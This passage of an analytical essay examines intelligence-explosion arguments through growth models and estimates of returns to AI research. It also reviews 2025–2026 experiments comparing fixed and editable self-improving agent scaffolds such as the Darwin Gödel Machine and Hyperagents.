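Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers agrees that no single method is likely to lead all the way from AI to AI++, but says the argument doesn't need one. It uses extendibility only to get from AI to AI+, and a small, finite amount is enough for that step. After that, more intelligent systems are supposed to find new methods, and the argument relies on the proportionality thesis to explain why they would succeed.

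McDermott also points out that a series of ever smaller gains can approach a limit. Chalmers replies that each new system in the argument is, by definition, more intelligent than the last by at least δ, which excludes such a series. This answers the logical objection but doesn't show that real machines would meet the definition. A method could be extendible enough to produce AI+ and then lead to successive gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent. So the argument needs extendibility to reach AI+, but extendibility gives us no reason to accept the step after that.

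A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. Suppose we train a superteacher, who is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion".

We can improve how we train teachers, so the method is extendible to some degree, but hardly anyone would expect an explosion. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and suggests that the limits of the brain would eventually shrink the gains. An AI designer could change the equivalent of the pupil's brain, which would remove one cause of diminishing returns, but there could be others. Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on the proportionality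 thesis, because he thinks the success of his argument may depend largely on it.

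## When self-improvement is linear, exponential or faster

Chalmers's argument counts generations of machines but doesn't specify how long each one takes. To work out how ability grows over time, researchers usually start from an equation for the rate of improvement:

dI/dt = k·Iʳ

Here, I is the system's ability on a numerical scale, dI/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes how strongly the system's present ability affects the rate of further improvement, so that doubling I multiplies the rate by 2ʳ.

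If the improver stays the same however good the system gets, r is 0 and ability rises by the same amount every year. If the improver gets better in proportion to the system, r is 1 and growth is exponential. When r is 1/2, a better system still improves faster, but less than proportionally. When r is 2, doubling the system's ability makes it improve four times as fast.

The table starts each system at 1 and sets k at 0.1 per year, so all four improve equally fast to begin with.

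| r | Ability after t years | After 9 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0.1t | 1.9 | 3 |
| 1/2 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 2.1 | 4 |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 10 | Infinite after 10 years |

In the last row, ability is 10 after nine years, 100 after 9.9 years, and passes every finite level before the end of year ten. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Any r above 1 produces one, after 1/(k(r − 1)) years if ability starts at 1.

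The 1960 model of world population that Thorstad mentions follows the same kind of curve as the last row. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that the model's creators fitted the curve to two thousand years of data and dated the singularity to Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth started to slow long before that date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, doubts that anyone working on such models of AI expects ability to become infinite. They expect the equation to fail before the singularity, but it could still be accurate while ability rises by many orders of magnitude.

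### Why exponential growth is a special case

An open design allows r to differ from 0 but doesn't determine its value, so a machine with an open design won't necessarily improve exponentially.

If r is 1/2, each improvement makes the next one come faster, so the process is recursive. But the percentage gain per year keeps falling, from 10 per cent at the start to 5 per cent when ability reaches 4. The exponent can be negative, if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the improver's ability to find them. With r at −1, ability after nine years would be only 1.7, less than in the first row of the table.

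Growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1, which economists call a "knife-edge" case. Exponents of 0.99, 1 and 1.01 give abilities of 2.45, 2.46 and 2.47 after nine years, differences too small to measure in a real system. But growth with an exponent of 0.99 eventually falls behind every exponential, while growth with an exponent of 1.01 reaches infinity after 1,000 years.

A fixed improver doesn't guarantee linear growth either. Gains have to shrink as a system nears the highest quality in its reachable set, and the equation can't describe this because it has no upper limit on quality.

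### When ideas get harder to find

Economists have a more detailed version of this equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain technological progress:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

When researchers apply it to AI, A is usually software efficiency, the amount of useful work AI systems get from a given amount of computing. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity.

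The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1/2, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because some of them do the same things or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is positive and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises, so growth is slower than exponential. In Jones's account, technology has still grown exponentially because the number of researchers has too.

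AI could change this by supplying the researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of computing, C. Twice the efficiency then means twice as many AI researchers, so L = C·A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on A, which corresponds to r in the simpler equation, has risen from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 when λ is larger than β, that is, when the growing number of researchers more than makes up for the growing difficulty of research.

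*The Singularity Has a Distribution* uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as an illustration. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent is −0.01 and progress is almost exactly linear. With AI researchers, the exponent is 1.39. If efficiency starts at 1 and the pace is 0.1 per year, as in the earlier table, efficiency would reach 1.9 after nine years with human researchers and 3.0 with AI researchers. With AI researchers, it would reach a singularity after about 26 years.

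A λ above 1 is odd, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord restricts λ to at most 1. Halving λ and β, to 0.70 and 0.505, would keep their ratio the same, but the singularity would then take about 51 years. So the ratio determines whether growth explodes, but the timing also depends on the sizes of λ and β.

In this model, the number of AI researchers explodes, but none of them becomes more intelligent. Ord regards it as something like a lower bound because AI systems could also work on increasing their own intelligence.

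### Estimates for AI software

Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research. (Many papers also call this ratio r, but here r is always the exponent in the first equation.) The returns are 1 if doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. Returns above 1 lead to a singularity in the model with AI researchers, and returns below 1 mean that growth gradually slows.

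If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady percentage rates, the extra effort must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty. The returns to research effort are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this method to recent data. The computing needed to run a model at a given level of performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. As continuous annual rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so the returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

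Tadepalli compares this figure with earlier ones. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, used computer chess for their estimate in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Eth and Davidson gave only a range in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and Davidson later produced a central estimate with Thomas Houlden. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated the returns separately for different kinds of AI.

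| Estimate | Main data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Speed of progress in several areas | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Running costs of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

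Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend both above and below it. The data are poor, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than these ranges. For the figures in the table, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers. A count of papers about language leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in the Transformer, which came largely from computer vision.

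They also tried counting both OpenAI's staff and its computing as research inputs. Computing grew faster than staff, so total inputs grew faster than staff alone, and their figures imply returns of about 0.96. They calculate that a shortage of computing power for experiments could cut all their estimates by two-thirds, to below 1.

The rate of software progress is even less certain than the inputs. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. If we divide by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, returns are 2.7 for tenfold progress, 0.8 for twofold and 4.5 for fiftyfold.

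Ho also doubts that all this progress came from research effort. Some inventions save more computing in larger models. For example, in one set of experiments, switching from an older type of network to the Transformer improved efficiency 6.3-fold in small training runs and 26-fold in runs thirty times as large. As companies trained larger models, measured efficiency would have risen even if nobody had invented anything new. If so, the estimates overstate the effect of research. Ho concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is possible but less likely than he had thought.

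### Conditions that the ratio leaves out

Running more AI researchers doesn't help with tasks that none of them can do. Tadepalli therefore adds a separate condition that AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Otherwise, progress eventually depends on how quickly people can do those tasks. Automating more tasks isn't enough alone, since it spreads the same amount of AI labour over more work.

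Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation using the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. An AI model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50 per cent of the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still requires people. This gives returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency is more likely to be the limiting factor.

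Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. That figure depends on the model and on how Tadepalli chose the ranges, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. But the results do show that efficiency progress is the most important thing to measure. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

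Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether the feedback is already strong enough for self-improvement to sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that a 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency raises a model's score by about 6.5 points, and assume that the returns to research are 1. Self-improvement can then sustain itself only if those 6.5 points also raise research productivity 2.7-fold, or about 15 per cent per point.

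Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points over more than a year. That averages only about 9 per cent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but they expect later points to raise productivity more than earlier ones. The most recent points could therefore have added considerably more than the 9 per cent average.

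The standard equation may also be wrong about very large numbers of researchers. It implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast at any moment. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to try each change and see the result before choosing the next.

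Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work would raise this limit. Trammell finds that if the tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual results still hold. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. So returns above 1 don't guarantee an explosion. There is hardly any evidence about how quickly such tools improve.

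Other parts of the economy could have the opposite effect. In one simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, full automation of software research produces a singularity within six years if AI also automates just 5 per cent of research in other sectors. The simulation again assumes that each improvement starts to speed up research immediately.

### Generation time

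It takes time to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help build the next one. Let Aₙ be ability after n of these cycles, and let the generation time Tₙ be the length of the nth cycle.

Suppose ability, A, starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of its ability. If improvement were continuous, at a rate of A² per year, ability would become infinite after one year. If each generation instead takes a year, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth year. This is much faster than exponential growth, but ability is finite at every date. The same is true however large the gains are, as long as generation times don't fall towards zero.

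Ord proves exactly what a singularity requires in this setting. Ability becomes infinite in finite time if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains in ability add up to more than any finite amount.

Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times have no finite total, the system can complete only finitely many generations by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so its ability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, ability can't pass a fixed limit even after infinitely many generations.

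To see that these conditions are also sufficient, suppose the generation times add up to four years, and choose any level of ability. Since the gains have no limit, the system passes that level after a finite number of generations, which it completes before the four years are over. This is true of every level, so ability grows without limit as the end of the fourth year approaches.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a process in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on them take over the research behind this speedup. After the first doubling, the AI systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The whole series of doublings takes 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

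Ord describes how the roboticist Hans Moravec found that a singularity doesn't require speed to double with each generation. It is enough for the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first. If it is only n times as fast, the generation times are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which have no finite total, so there is no singularity.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall to zero. Suppose no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it and every later doubling take a month. Growth is then exponential, with computers getting about 4,000 times faster every year. Ord considers this sort of path plausible for AI. Growth would be exponential at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortened the generation times, become exponential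 again at a much higher rate, and finally level off.

Generation times also differ between the layers of a design, from seconds for a scaffold to decades for a new kind of chip-making machine. Ord expects the fastest loops, such as rewriting a scaffold around a frozen model, to run out of improvements soon if the rest of the system stays the same.

Self-improvement can be very fast without a singularity, so the absence of one should not be reassuring. Suppose one system's nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies its ability A by 2 to the power A. Ord's theorem shows that this never produces a singularity, but if ability starts at 1, it grows to a 620-digit number in just over two years. A second system's nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to its ability. This system reaches a singularity after about 101 years, but after fifty years it has gained only about 69 units.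 Even a constant tenfold speed-up, which leaves the shape of the growth curve unchanged, would produce a decade's progress every year.

Accelerating growth is not enough to show that a singularity is coming. If ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, growth would be faster than any exponential, but ability would never reach infinity. The same is true if ability, A, improves continuously rather than in separate generations, at a rate of A·log A. Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred that equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

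### How the choice of scale changes the curve

The value of r also depends on how we measure ability. If a system's score grows exponentially, r is 1, but the logarithm of that score grows linearly, so r is 0 on the logarithmic scale. Elo ratings in chess are related to the odds of winning in the same way. A fixed improver therefore produces linear growth only on a scale where the same effort always adds the same number of points.

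Gains can also shrink on one scale while growing on another, as with the program whose success rate per step rose from 90 to 99 to 99.9 per cent. So it may be unclear whether an AI system is improving exponentially, even with perfect data.

Ord points out that whether there is a singularity depends much less on the scale of measurement. If a score becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm. The same is true of any two measures if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too.

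Some measures don't have this relationship. If a program stopped making mistakes, its average time between failures would become infinite, but its success rate would only reach 100 per cent. Ord thinks that METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. A model with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of task in METR's tests with perfect reliability, however long they were, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

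## Experiments with fixed and editable improvers

In the growth equation, a system's ability speeds up its improvement only if the improver gets better too. Since 2023, researchers have built AI agents that can rewrite their own improvers, and some have run the same agents with the improver held fixed to see how much difference rewriting the improver makes.

These agents use a language model whose weights never change, so only the scaffold around it improves. One round typically goes like this:

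1. The system picks a parent from the versions it has stored. At first there is only one.
2. The improver, which consists of the model with some instructions and tools, reads the parent's code and past results and edits the code.
3. The evaluator gives the changed version, or child, a set of tasks and scores it.
4. If the child works, the system stores it with its score, and it can become a parent later.

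With a fixed improver, the original version makes every edit in step 2. With an editable improver, the parent makes the edits, using any inherited changes to the editing procedure.

### STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Eric Zelikman and three colleagues released an early system of this kind, STOP (the Self-Taught Optimizer), in 2023. Its improver is a program that uses a language model to improve other programs, and it can also be run on its own code. According to *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, STOP scores a new improver by the usefulness of the programs it produces. Zelikman and colleagues found that repeated rounds of self-editing raised average performance with GPT-4 but lowered it with weaker models.

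Jenny Zhang and four colleagues released the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) in 2025. It is named after the Gödel machine but tests each rewrite instead of proving that it is worthwhile. Its agents write software, so they need much the same skills for their tasks as for editing themselves.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) describes the procedure. In a typical round, the system randomly picks a task that the parent failed. A separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of the attempt and proposes a general improvement to the agent. The parent then edits its own code to carry out the proposal. The child attempts ten tasks, then another 50 or 60 if it does well enough.

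The DGM stores working agents in an archive and chooses parents from it at random, with probabilities proportional to

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

Here s is the agent's score, c is the number of children it has, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. An agent that scores 0.5 and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After four children its weight is 0.1, slightly less than the 0.12 of a childless agent that scores 0.3. The system therefore mostly builds on good agents but sometimes returns to a weaker one, which helps when changes to the best agent so far stop producing improvements.

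On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent in 80 rounds. When the initial agent made all the edits, the best score was 39 per cent. Without an archive, when each working agent replaced the one before, it was 23 per cent.

### Whether the DGM's agents made better edits

These results suggest that the agents became better at improving themselves. But He analysed the experiments' public logs and found little sign that the agents' edits got better.

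In 145 cases, the logs record whether an edit fixed the failure that prompted it. The edit did so in 8.3 per cent of these cases, whereas it fixed an average of 11.6 per cent of the parent agent's other failures. The edits were meant to be general, so one could be useful without fixing the failure that prompted it, but showing the system a specific failure apparently didn't help it to fix that failure. Edits by higher-scoring agents also raised scores no more than edits by lower-scoring ones. A typical edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six others.

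Scores can still rise a long way if the system selects among such edits. If each edit is equally likely to raise or lower a score by five points, the average change is zero, but a system that stores the results and builds mostly on the better ones will still improve its score. He simulated the DGM using edits with an average effect of zero and the same spread of effects and rate of broken agents as in the real runs.

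| Version | Actual best score | Median best score in simulation | Range of 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents edit themselves | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Initial agent makes all edits | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

The simulation shows that selection could explain the DGM's results, but not that it does, because He took the simulation's settings from the runs it was meant to explain. It also shows that the fixed editor's 39 per cent on SWE-bench is within the range that the self-editing version could have produced by chance. The logs contain only one run of each version on that benchmark.

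Self-editing may also have helped by producing fewer broken agents. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) reports that 51.3 per cent of the agents generated by the full DGM could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the initial agent made the edits. An improver that breaks fewer of its successors is better even if its successful edits are no more valuable. But the figure was also 32.5 per cent when agents edited themselves without the archive, so self-editing wasn't enough on its own.

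### How Hyperagents makes the whole improver editable

The DGM can edit only part of its improver. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that its instructions for writing proposals are fixed, and are always to plan an improvement to the agent's coding ability. That suits an agent whose job is coding. But if its job were writing poetry, getting better at the job wouldn't make it any better at editing its own code, and the fixed instructions would be aimed at the wrong kind of improvement.

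Adding a second improver to improve the first would leave the second fixed unless there were a third, and so on. Hyperagents, which Zhang and colleagues released in March 2026 and revised in November, avoids this by combining the part that solves tasks and the improver in one Python program, all of which the improver can edit, including itself.

The initial program is deliberately simple. It solves a task by calling the language model once and returning the reply. The improver has a tool for running commands, a tool for editing files, and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. It can also look up the results of earlier versions and how many rounds are left.

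Hyperagents can change its prompts, tools, memory, number of model calls, and way of reading the model's replies. It can't change the model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues accept that some part of any real system is fixed, and say only that less is fixed in theirs than in the DGM.

Some improvers added tools to track their own progress. For example, one wrote a program that compares the average score of the last five versions with that of the five before them. Another kept notes on what it had learned. One set of notes concerned agents that had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Version 55 was right 63 per cent of the time but predicted acceptance for only a quarter of the papers, while version 64 was right 61 per cent of the time and predicted acceptance for about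 half. A later change overcorrected, and version 66 predicted acceptance for 94 per cent of papers and was right only 52 per cent of the time. The improver recorded this and wrote stricter grounds for rejection. The initial improver could look up the same scores but had no built-in way to pass conclusions like these to the next round.

### Results on paper review and robot training

Zhang and colleagues compared Hyperagents with several alternatives. Each system had to learn two tasks together, paper review and robot training. In paper review, the agent reads a paper on AI and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot training, the agent writes a reward function, a formula for scoring the behaviour of a simulated four-legged robot, and the robot then learns by trial and error to get a high score. The agents practised writing reward functions for walking forward, but the final test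 required one that would get the robot's body as high off the ground as possible.

Two of the alternatives were the original DGM and a customised DGM, whose fixed instructions the researchers rewrote by hand to suit the new tasks. In both, the agent that carries out the instructions can still change. Only the version labelled "fixed improver" below keeps the whole improver unchanged.

The researchers ran each system five times, for 100 rounds each time. The table gives the median test scores, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

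| System | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Customised DGM | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

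The full Hyperagents system did significantly better on both tasks than the version with a fixed improver. This is the most direct evidence so far that making the improver editable can help, because the two versions started with the same code and the same model. The original DGM did badly, as expected, since its instructions were about coding.

The paper-review scores exaggerate the difference, however. The initial agent scored zero because its replies weren't in the required format, not because the model couldn't judge papers. The figures in the agent's notes imply that about half of the papers it practised on had been accepted, so an agent that guessed at random in the right format would have scored about 0.5. The median run with a fixed improver apparently never solved the formatting problem. That is a failure of the improver, but it is weak evidence of how well a fixed improver could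 refine an agent that already worked.

The formatting problem may have affected robot training too. An agent that failed a short initial test on either task got no further evaluation on the other. An improver could therefore get little credit for a good reward function because the same agent formatted its paper reviews wrongly. Even so, the fixed improver raised the robot score from 0.060 to 0.213.

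A more demanding comparison is with systems that people had adapted to the task. Hyperagents scored higher than the customised DGM on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. Five runs are too few to settle this. An exact version of the test that Zhang and colleagues used can give a significant result only if one system scores higher in all five pairs of runs, so it could easily miss a moderate advantage. A paper-reviewing agent built by other researchers scored 0.630, within Hyperagents' confidence interval.

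The customised DGM often produced reward functions that taught the robot to stand tall, while hyperagents almost always produced ones that taught it to jump, which gets the body higher.

The editable improver was better at finding good task-solving programs within 100 rounds. This is a useful gain, but it doesn't show that the fixed improver had a lower limit on what it could ever achieve. Both could write any Python program around the same model, so in principle both could reach the same task-solving programs.

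The final agents may also have used more computing power per task. The initial agent called the model once, whereas later ones could call it any number of times, and some reviewed papers in several stages. Each system had the same number of rounds in the comparison, but not necessarily the same amount of computation.

### Coding and mathematics grading

In coding, an editable improver brought no clear advantage. Zhang and colleagues gave Hyperagents 80 rounds on Polyglot, a set of programming problems in several languages, to match an earlier experiment with the DGM. On the 50 problems used during training, Hyperagents rose from 0.140 to 0.340 and the DGM from 0.140 to 0.380. On the full set, most of which was new to the agents, Hyperagents rose from 0.084 to 0.267 and the DGM from 0.142 to 0.307. The gains are similar, and the DGM ended slightly ahead both times. Hyperagents did this without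 instructions designed for coding, but its editable improver did no better than a fixed one for which people had already written suitable instructions.

The strongest evidence that Hyperagents improved its improver comes from testing the improver on a new subject. Zhang and colleagues took one agent from each of the five runs on paper review and robot training, choosing agents whose descendants had improved quickly. They then gave each agent 50 rounds to produce a program for grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. Each agent's improver stayed fixed during those rounds, so the experiment measured how good the improver had already become. They also transferred the improver and the task-solving part separately.

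| What was transferred | Gain in test score after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task-solving part only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Improver only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Almost all the benefit came from the improver. An improver that had learned from tasks involving research papers and robots was much better than the original at producing a mathematics grader, a task new to both. Improvers from the customised DGM showed no gain in the same test.

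The initial agents again scored zero because of formatting mistakes, so the transferred improvers may have learned in part to check for them. That would be a general and useful lesson, but a smaller achievement than learning to make a working agent steadily better, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

In another experiment, the improvers could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds. The median score reached 0.640 in runs that started from the transferred agents and 0.610 in runs that started from the original agent, a difference that wasn't significant. The transferred improvers' head start had therefore mostly disappeared by the end. They also finished only 0.010 above the transferred improvers that stayed fixed, despite having four times as many rounds. Experience on other tasks seems to have made progress much faster without making the final result much better.

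Hyperagents could also improve on good human-designed systems. Zhang and colleagues started one run with a transferred improver and ProofAutoGrader, an existing mathematics grader. After 200 rounds, accuracy on the full set of grading problems had risen from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The transfer test compares the original improver with a later one, which shows that the improver got better during a run. To show that the process continues, they would need a series of improvers, each better than the last when given the same starting agent and the same number of rounds.

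### Other comparisons in 2026

Several other groups compared fixed and editable improvers in 2026, and mostly found smaller differences.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) provides the cleanest comparison. It took a system that had already been through one stage of improvement and improved it again, once with the original improver and once with a rewritten version of that improver, using the same budget and the same hidden test problems. The original added 4.9 points and the rewritten version added 7.2. Since both started from a working system, this difference can't come from fixing a formatting error at the beginning. However, the comparison covers only one step from an old improver to a new one.

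In *SelfSearch* (2026), agents improved themselves without receiving scores during the search. Keeping the improver fixed lowered the final success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 percentage points with a GPT model and by 2.9 with a DeepSeek model, though the fixed improver did slightly better in one of the GPT lineages. Removing the records of previous rounds lowered the rate by 2.1 and 2.9 points, so keeping those records mattered at least as much as making the improver editable.

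*SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) tested systems on a set of combat tasks. One system, which started from a ready-made DeepSeek scaffold, scored 1.326 with an editable improver and 1.207 with a fixed one. Hyperagents scored 1.433, the highest of these, but apparently none of the 80 changes it kept were to its improver. Systems explicitly allowed to revise their improvers did so much more often. A score from a system with an editable improver is therefore evidence of recursive self-improvement only if the improver has actually changed.

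Even an improver that can change may become more specialised instead of better at improvement in general. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, let an agent that controls a simulated robot arm rewrite both its written rules and the instructions for revising them. In five separate runs, rewriting the rules helped the agents succeed in 18 to 42 more of 99 new test episodes than at the start, mainly because they had learned to do more with each call to the model.

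Rewriting the method of revision was harder. At first, the system filled the method's text with instructions for operating this particular robot, which would help with present tasks but not with learning about another robot. Yang and Xu added a check that rejected anything specific to the robot, and the system then produced one new method that passed its tests. The new method led to higher scores than the old one in three fresh runs, which were too few to establish that it was better. The arm also touched the table, which counted as unsafe, in two test episodes with the new method and none with the old.

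*Who Improves the Robot?* also mentions a system called VERSE, whose researchers found that changing the improvement method didn't help in every setting. Judging from these studies, an editable improver can probably beat a fixed one, but usually by a modest amount when the starting system already works.

### Rewriting the scaffold or trying again

Even a fixed improver needs a lot of computing power to test dozens of scaffolds. A developer could use that power for something simpler, such as letting the original agent attempt each task several times.

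Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared these uses of computation on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents solve by typing commands. They allowed every method five attempts or rounds per task and averaged the results across three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. When a method had no access to the tests, the model had to judge its own work.

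| Method | Tasks solved without tests | Tasks solved with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts, keeping the best | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Improving one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Improving a separate scaffold for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Without tests, trying to improve a shared scaffold gave slightly worse results than leaving it alone. With GPT-5.4, the changes lowered the score from 75.3 to 69.7 per cent, presumably because the model misjudged which ones had helped. With tests, trying to improve the scaffold brought a small gain, but making five attempts did much better.

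The second column puts the shared scaffold at a disadvantage because it scores the scaffold on a single attempt, while the simpler methods succeed if any of five attempts passes. When every method is scored on five attempts, the shared scaffold reaches 79.0 per cent, compared with 82.0 for separate attempts and 87.1 for successive revisions. The gap is smaller, but the simpler methods are still ahead.

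A better scaffold should have an advantage in the long run, since a developer improves it once and can then use it on any number of new tasks, while extra attempts have to be repeated for each task. To test this, Wang and colleagues improved a scaffold on 45 tasks, used ten more to choose the best version, and tried it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2 per cent both before and after. Each of the 34 tasks accounts for about three percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it showed no sign of a large one.

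*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found a related problem with scaffolds for competition mathematics. The selected scaffolds' accuracy was more than ten per cent lower on new problems than on the problems used to choose them, even when the scaffolds came from independent random samples with no evolution. If a developer tries 50 scaffolds and keeps the highest scorer, its score is probably due to luck as well as quality, and the luck won't carry over to the next test.

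The results were very different on unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. Wang and colleagues compared agents that could rewrite their scaffolds while they played with agents that could only revise their play. Rewriting the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2, an increase of about 80 per cent for both. The agents wrote tools to compare successive images, for example, and to record which actions led from one state to another. On one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score went from 11.8 to 100. The gains on a second set of games were smaller, at 13 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 9 per cent for GPT-5.4.

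Wang and colleagues suggest that a plain command line is enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that the models can solve, so a better scaffold can add little. The games leave far more room for improvement and give detailed feedback after each action. This fits the idea that new tools can extend what a frozen model can do, but only where a lack of tools was the obstacle.

These experiments kept the improvement procedure for the shared scaffold fixed, so they don't test editable improvers directly. But they do mean that anyone who claims a benefit from self-improvement should compare it with using the same computing power for more attempts. Hyperagents' comparison with a fixed improver doesn't test this.

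### How much depends on the model

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) later found that improved scaffolds can help with new Terminal-Bench tasks after all. Xu gave four models the same 49-line scaffold and let each one rewrite it five times. Each model used its current scaffold both to solve tasks and to edit the scaffold, so every change could also affect the improver. Each round used 60 new tasks from five benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, and Xu measured the results on tasks the model had never seen.

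| Model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | +5.26 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +4.95 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.93 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Ended below the starting score |

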